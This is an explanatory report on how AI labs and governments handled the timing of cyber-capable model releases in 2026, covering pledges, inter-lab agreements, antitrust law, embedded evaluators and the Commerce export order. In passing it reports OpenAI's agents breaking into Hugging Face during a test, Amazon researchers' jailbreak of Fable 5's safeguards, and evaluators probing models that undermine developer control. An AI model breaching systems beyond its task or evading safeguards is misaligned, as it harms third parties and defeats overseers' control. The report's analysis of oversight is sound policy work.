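Tech Trenches describes a similar change in Anthropic's pledges. In June the company offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, which the blog thought would never happen. In November it committed to a delay whether or not rivals joined, but it could end the delay whenever it was satisfied with its own work. The blog found neither pledge convincing.

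### Is danger good publicity?

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that the product is powerful. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing around the same time as product launches and financing events. On 12 September, Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. His second essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

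The pattern is also weak evidence because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events that warnings on random dates would often have fallen near one. About 56% of the days from 7 April to 1 December were within eleven days of at least one of eight events: the launches of Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5 and the three later Fable and Mythos versions, the confidential share filing in June, the public filing in October, and the listing in November.

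Two changes in Anthropic's market value are weak evidence of how investors regard safety delays. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, so index funds had to buy the shares. The rise therefore gives little support to the charge that warnings help the company. Scripps News reports that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion.

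Warnings could also benefit Anthropic by encouraging rules that weaken its competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam criticised the essay's proposals for this reason, arguing that large labs can afford many lawyers and would end up writing rules that keep others out. Tech Trenches makes a similar point about what tests and waiting periods would cost a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares. This motive would better explain a warning about the whole industry than a decision by Anthropic to hold back one of its own models.

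Publicity is also a weak explanation for the Mythos delay. A company that only wanted attention could have announced that its model was dangerous and sold it to the public a week later. Anthropic waited 63 days between the announcement and the public release, while OpenAI was already selling a model that performed about as well in some tests. The wait may have made the product seem more valuable, but it also gave customers time to choose OpenAI.

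The prospectus is another reason to doubt that Anthropic uses danger mainly to impress investors. CBS News found a warning there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If warnings of danger were its best way to attract investors, it would probably have emphasized them more.

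## What can competing labs agree among themselves?

When a lab delayed a model in 2026, it did so alone, and its rivals could launch in the meantime. An agreement between labs could prevent that. Labs already share technical warnings, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access. But as far as the public record shows, no lab has agreed on a release date with a rival, and such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

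The table lists six possible agreements, from the least binding to the most.

| Agreement | What labs exchange | Who checks | How a lab could cheat | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and flaws | Attack methods, jailbreaks, software flaws | Usually nobody | Keep a discovery quiet | Exists |
| Common vetting | Lists of approved or banned users | The labs or a shared vetting body | Accept a customer the others refused | An idea, with no public pledge |
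| Common safeguard tests | Test methods and results | Outside evaluators | Loosen the safeguards after the test | Evaluators work at two labs, but on different questions |
| Notice before release | Launch date and the model's abilities | The rivals | Give late or vague notice | Proposed for models that fail a safety test |
| Agreed waiting period | A promise not to release before a set date | Anyone can see a public launch | Claim that the rule doesn't cover the model | Proposed in general terms |
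| Joint pause | A promise to stop development | Evaluators inside each lab | Keep training in secret | Proposed; Anthropic has offered to join one |

### Sharing threats and flaws

Suppose OpenAI bans a criminal who has been using its model to attack hospitals. The criminal can try to open an account with Anthropic the same day. If OpenAI shares the attack method and the addresses of the criminal's servers, Anthropic has a better chance of spotting the criminal. Labs can also warn one another about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

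The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information of this kind. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

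Labs could also compare the flaws their models find before reporting them, so maintainers would get fewer duplicate reports. A short standard description, such as the file and function that contain the flaw, might be enough to find most matches. But more people would then know about unfixed flaws.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack or ways to block one. It was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It was originally due to expire in September 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that Congress has let it lapse twice.

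The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations want Congress to keep the extension. But in July, after a dispute over Iran and funding, the Senate voted 50–46 on opening debate on the bill, too few votes to proceed. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. A lapse wouldn't forbid sharing, but a cautious company might share less or wait for its lawyers' advice.

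### The August letter

On 27 August, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations joined OpenAI in signing its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter's three principles are that current security practices won't be enough, that more defenders need AI with cyber skills, and that the response has to be collective.

The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident already under way. They ask security companies to share tested playbooks and help essential services install protection. They ask governments to fund those services and expand trusted access. They ask AI companies to provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical help, and to share credible threat assessments.

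The letter contains no deadlines or funding pledges, so it's hard to hold any signatory to it. The signatories suggest measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but set no targets. OpenAI's separate promise of $1 billion for defenders with few resources is easier to check.

The letter also does not address when labs should release models. Its signatories want defenders to use the time they have better, and they think the worldwide spread of cyber skills can be "a net positive" because no single company should control the future. Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down 16 days after the letter, so the company evidently saw no conflict between these views and a slower pace.

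### Common vetting

Each lab runs its own checks on defenders, so a hospital that wants models from both Anthropic and OpenAI has to apply twice, and a fraudster rejected by one lab can try the other. A shared vetting body could solve both problems. It could also make mistakes worse, because a researcher it wrongly rejected would lose access to every lab's models.

A lab would be tempted to cheat by accepting a customer the others had turned away. The others might not notice unless the vetting body could compare its decisions with each lab's customer list. But customer lists are commercially valuable, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* includes customers, along with prices and strategic plans, in the information competitors should be wary of exchanging. A vetting body that told each lab only whether an applicant had passed would reveal much less.

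### What became of the evaluator pledges

A rival won't trust a lab's promise unless somebody can check it. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment.

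Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture's independence is questionable because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators who think embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

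The nonprofit METR got closer to what Amodei had promised. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

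Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. The other evaluators had less freedom in October. SecureBio, reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Johnson later said METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had employee-like access, so either Anthropic had widened the arrangement by then or Johnson's description was imprecise.

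OpenAI took about nine weeks to announce its evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with a limited assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test the systems that monitor models. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

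This access is useful, but it is less than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would discourage most people with something awkward to report.

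OpenAI also has some control over how evaluators use what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI told reporters that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He may hold a grudge, but he had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

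Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI have promised less than OpenAI and Anthropic. All six signed a voluntary White House document in September, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The document commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but a lab could do that while giving much narrower access.

### Common safeguard tests

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two labs have the beginnings of a common inspector. But METR has different access at each lab and studies different things, so its findings won't show which lab is safer. Most of the evaluators at OpenAI are looking for models that misbehave on their own. Their work could help prevent another accident like the Hugging Face attack, but it won't show whether a criminal can get around the safeguards on a public model. Accenture's work at Anthropic does include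 testing safeguards.

A common test for cyber models could be fairly simple. The same team would spend the same number of hours trying to misuse each lab's public model, then count how many attack tasks it completed from a fixed set. The team would have to repeat the test whenever a lab changed its safeguards, as Anthropic did when it reduced the number of cyber blocks in Fable 5.2. Otherwise a lab could pass with strict settings and then relax them.

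Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If two labs made the same claim, such as "an ordinary user can complete no more than 20 of these 100 attack tasks", their results would be comparable. A good result would still be limited evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know how far such results apply outside the settings where researchers test the model.

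### Notice before release, and waiting periods

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme designed by the policy researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

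This scheme would need to change for cyber models, because defenders such as Mozilla need the same ability that would make a model fail the test. A failed test of the safeguards would be a better trigger. The lab could then delay the public release while keeping the model available to vetted defenders.

Labs could also give notice of every launch, even when a model had passed its tests. If defenders also received the notice, they could arrange extra staff for the coming patches. A rival might use the notice to launch first, but labs could reduce this risk by telling an independent body, which would pass on only what others needed to know.

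An agreed waiting period would go further. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed before April that vetted defenders would get each new cyber model 90 days before the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders on 7 April, so it couldn't have released that model publicly until 6 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. If it had given the model only to defenders that day, the public would have waited until 22 July.

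The labs would have to decide whether the second lab also had to give defenders a full 90 days. If the period started when any lab first gave defenders a comparable model, both could have gone public on 6 July. That would give the second lab less reason to resent the rule, but defenders with access only to its model would have had 74 days with it.

Under either version, many fixes for open-source flaws would still have reached users' machines only after the public release.

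Public launch dates are easy to check, so a lab would more likely cheat by claiming that the agreement didn't cover its release. It could call the release a general coding model, or loosen the restrictions on an existing cyber model and argue that the result wasn't new. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber partly by loosening the restrictions on GPT-5.4, so the labs would have to agree in advance whether such a version counts as a new model.

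### Joint pauses

A joint pause is harder to check than a waiting period because a lab can train a model without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic offered in June to join a verified pause, but labs would still need to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would decide.

In their July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports that Altman had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. This suggests some support at the top of the company, but employees signed the petition as individuals, so it didn't bind any lab.

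In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because each lab doubted that the others would follow. Unlike that appeal, the 2026 petition asks a government to help with this problem. Many of its signatories work at the companies that would have to stop.

### When an agreement becomes illegal

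Suppose three carmakers agreed to hold back their new models until spring. Customers would have less choice all winter, and each company could charge more for its old cars without competing against a rival's new ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade in this way.

Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. An agreed waiting period carries a similar risk, since it also determines when competitors can sell their products.

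The problem is worse because cyber models are also useful for other work. Ordinary programmers also used GPT-5.5 and would have lost up to 90 days of access under the waiting period in the example. A narrower agreement might let each lab release its model on time but require it to block the model's cyber abilities for longer. Fewer customers would lose access, but the agreement would still restrict what competitors sold.

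Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product.

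The legal risk depends on the design of the agreement. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact is the riskiest. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order any pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab from selling its product. He also points out that notice, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work but help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

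Sharing security information is much safer legally. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A description of an attack helps a rival block it but reveals little about prices or plans. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

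### What the law might allow

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's Lehane had said in September that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. He may well be right, but his claim doesn't cover an agreement to delay a product.

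Officials from both parties were sceptical of an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Department of Justice's antitrust division, thought the existing rules left enough room and offered to meet any lab with a concern. One of his predecessors, Jonathan Kanter, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their own products safe. That is true of a lab's own safeguards, but a lab's caution can't protect defenders from a rival's careless release.

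A lab could take up Woodward's offer through the department's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and officials say whether they currently intend to challenge it. Even a favourable answer wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. An existing law on joint research offers protection that Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as only partial. The department and the FTC are also considering new guidance on how competitors may work together.

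Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because a lab that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. He doesn't expect such a law soon, and he opposes a general antitrust exemption because labs could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

### Would an agreement protect the leading labs?

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

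The labs would benefit commercially from an agreed delay, even if everyone involved sincerely wanted to protect defenders. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a delay would let every participant sell its current models for longer before a better one appeared. The labs could also keep prices higher.

An agreement that binds only its members can't easily shut out other companies. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all waited 90 days, Cohere could release a comparable model on the first day and win some of their customers. The risk of entrenching large labs is greater if a government makes the rule compulsory, because small companies would then have to pay for the same tests and evaluators. It is also greater if members keep useful threat information or a shared list of vetted customers to themselves. Labs could partly address this risk by letting any developer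 join on the same terms and having someone outside the industry set the rules.

A voluntary agreement wouldn't bind open-weight or Chinese developers. In the invented example with three closed labs, halving each lab's risk of a leak lengthens the defenders' window by 1.2 months if an equivalent open-weight model arrives after seven months, but by only half a month if it arrives after four. If it arrives after seven months but a fourth closed lab refuses to improve, the other three labs' improvements add 0.9 months.

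An agreement among American labs could therefore still help, but it would help less as open-weight developers catch up. It might also slow those developers slightly, if they train on the outputs of public American models. The labs have most to gain from agreeing to delay models that can build advanced exploits, since open-weight models were furthest behind at this in the summer. They would gain much less from delaying models that only find flaws about as well as one anybody can download.

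## What have governments done and proposed about release timing?

A government can delay a lab even if the lab would never join a voluntary agreement. The US government used a legal order to do this once in 2026, for 18 days in June, and the order covered only one of two competing labs. Otherwise it relied on requests and voluntary tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to create a legal power to block dangerous models, but the waiting period he proposed in November wouldn't delay a public release.

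### Requests and briefings in the spring

Around the end of April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos because of national security concerns. Axios relayed the report but did not say how firm the request was. Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June, so any delay probably lasted no more than six weeks.

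OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public at about the same time, so keeping Mythos Preview within a small group couldn't keep the underlying ability scarce. Restricting access could still lower the risk of a leak, but it left more defenders waiting to use the model.

Governments were also potential customers. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes an April event in Washington where OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defence practitioners. Agencies had to pass the same vetting as companies. OpenAI also began briefing Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

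Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to at least two federal organisations. The National Security Agency (NSA) was testing the model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards. Some parts of the government wanted to avoid Anthropic, while others wanted to use its model or limit who else could have it.

### The June order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. The final order relies on voluntary cooperation. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

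Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. In his letter to the company, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

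The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so Americans lost access too.

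On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but many foreign Glasswing members still had to wait for Mythos 5.

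### Why GPT-5.5 stayed available

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter named only Anthropic's two models. The letter didn't require Commerce to compare them with GPT-5.5, and Lutnick offered no comparison.

The order probably followed from a complaint about Fable 5 and Anthropic's response to it, without any wider assessment of which models were most dangerous. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. According to Axios, the administration said that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

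Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the results are specific enough for Amazon or the government to check.

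If Anthropic is right, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard but gained no ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had set its filter to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a small error wouldn't let a dangerous one through. It says Amazon's prompts fell within that margin. The government may have worried, reasonably, that a method that worked on minor flaws would lead to worse ones, but it never made that case in public.

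Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before it came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve customers' access one by one during a preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reports that OpenAI gave the government the names of its trusted partners.

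| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of restriction | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Request |
| When it came | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | At first nobody; from 26 June, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | About two weeks |

In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed that the government had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. This may be legally correct, but the administration had just shut down a rival's product, so OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse. The Information reported that Altman told staff that limiting the preview was the best way to reach a wide release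 quickly.

### Was the order legal?

According to the Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

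Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies imitate a model through distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because ordinary software poses a similar problem. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the rules on deemed exports don't cover compiled programs.

Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, to justify restricting all foreigners. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave these questions unsettled.

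Congress also asked about the order. A *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office described it as a significant new use of export law that mattered to the wider industry. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A lab that wants to avoid another order can't easily tell what would trigger one or who would have to agree to it.

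### What does restricting one of two similar models achieve?

Withdrawing one model gives defenders little extra time if attackers can use another for the same job. In the earlier invented example, each lab's model reaches attackers at a rate of 1/18 a month. The chance that at least one of two models reaches them within 18 days is 6.4%, and withdrawing one model lowers it to 3.2%.

According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak did not unlock Fable 5's most advanced abilities. The order would have mattered more if the jailbreak had done so. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic's best models were still ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits in June, so attackers would have gained something they couldn't get from OpenAI. A government that saw signs of this could sensibly have stopped the release first and investigated afterwards.

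The withdrawal harmed defenders, and Axios reports that it weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Organisations that had just switched to Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. The withdrawal did not affect attackers using GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model. It also gave some of Anthropic's customers a reason to try OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI's safeguards were better.

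The order led Anthropic to train a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic might have done this after a phone call, without an order. But if the administration is right that the company hadn't taken the problem seriously, some pressure was probably necessary.

Restricting a single product also gives companies an incentive to hurt a competitor by reporting a jailbreak in its model to the government, even if their own models have the same weakness. Nothing suggests that Amazon, a Glasswing partner, acted for this reason. Officials could reduce the problem by testing each reported method on every comparable model before restricting one of them.

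They would also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily other people could learn the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic helped design the scale after defending itself on that point, so an outside body should probably do the scoring.

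### Who tests models before release?

UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, do most of the public testing. Both measure a model's abilities and look for ways around its safeguards, and CAISI can also test models in classified settings.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because testers learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. Testers also need the finished version to learn whether an ordinary user could get past its safeguards.

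How early testers get a model depends on the developer. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked for weeks with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower method. Several weeks of testing can show that safeguards are hard to break, but hundreds of millions of users will try things that the testers didn't.

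The June executive order called for a more regular process. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create classified tests of cyber ability. The agencies would also set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for a framework under which developers could approach the government before a release. BGR describes a voluntary 30-day review window.

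Neither UK AISI nor the US centre can order a lab to wait. A bad test result could still delay a launch, because the lab might want to fix the problem or be reluctant to ignore a public warning. Commerce could also respond by imposing another licence requirement, if the courts allowed it. Without such a requirement, a lab that disagreed with the testers could release on schedule.

The US centre, now known by the acronym CAISSI (Euronews, *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI*, 2026), had become less useful as a public check by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. In the summer it had published some of the best evidence on how far open-weight models lagged at exploits. Hospitals and software makers can't use such results to plan if the centre now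 shares them only with officials.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the centre into law. If passed, the bill might make the centre harder to redirect or close, but the centre would still need separate legal authority to delay a release.

### What binds the labs in December 2026?

Most of the rules require labs to disclose information or promise to behave well. Only two give a government a realistic way to stop a cyber model from reaching the public, and both have serious limits.

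| Rule | What it requires | Can it stop a cyber release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside evaluator | No, it is voluntary |
| US export law | A licence, if Commerce asks for one | It did in June, on doubtful legal grounds |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
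| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and objects that it is nonbinding. A signatory could break it by releasing a model without an outside evaluation and face only bad publicity. The Accord also sets no release dates or minimum head start for defenders.

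The EU has the strongest formal power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Such an order works badly against a single dangerous release, because attackers elsewhere could keep using the model while European defenders lost access to it.

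The state laws can still help indirectly with cyber releases. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, so outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its plan. But developers write these plans themselves, and Mowshowitz worries that labs will write one document for the law and follow another. He notes that Anthropic prepared one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. Illinois has also passed a transparency law, SB 315.

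In September the United States and China also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. One government could use it to warn the other that agents had escaped a test or that thieves had stolen a model. The warning could help defenders react faster, but the channel gives neither country any say over when the other's labs release a model.

### Proposals for compulsory rules

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the US government regulates aircraft. An outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

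He wanted this power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic cited its support for such a power when it objected to the export order. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair, clear process based on technical facts. That position is consistent with the June proposal, though it also served the company's interests, since its product had just become unavailable.

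His November principles went further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before general release. Regulators could stop any of those stages. The earlier assessments matter for cyber models because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, when a rule that began on release day would not yet have applied.

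| | Amodei, June | Amodei, November | OpenAI, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Frontier companies only | OpenAI and its partners |
| Tests | Compulsory, in four areas | Compulsory, with earlier risk assessments | No compulsory tests in its summary |
| What a regulator could block | Release | Release, training and internal use | Nothing in its summary |
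| Waiting period | None | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | None |

OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026), puts more emphasis on getting tools to defenders. Its five pillars are to widen access to defensive tools, coordinate with government and industry, strengthen security around OpenAI's most capable cyber models, monitor and control how people use those models, and help users protect themselves. Most of this needs no new law, so it could help a water utility sooner than a bill in Congress would. It wouldn't restrain a rival that released a dangerous model.

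By November, OpenAI's leaders had moved closer to Amodei's position. Lotz reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, along with their limits on superintelligence. Amodei's proposals remained more specific about what a regulator could do.

### What the 60 to 90 days would delay

The waiting period in Amodei's November essay would limit how a lab used a much more capable new model in its own research, not when it released the model. For 60 to 90 days, the lab couldn't use that model to improve the abilities of the next one. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors with no human involvement, and to give people time to study each new model before a lab uses it this way.

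If a lab finished training a model on 1 March, a 90-day rule would bar it from using the model to help build a successor until 30 May. The lab could still sell the model to the public on 15 March, so the rule would give defenders no head start. Because safety and security work would be exempt, the lab could use the model to find flaws in its own systems from the first day.

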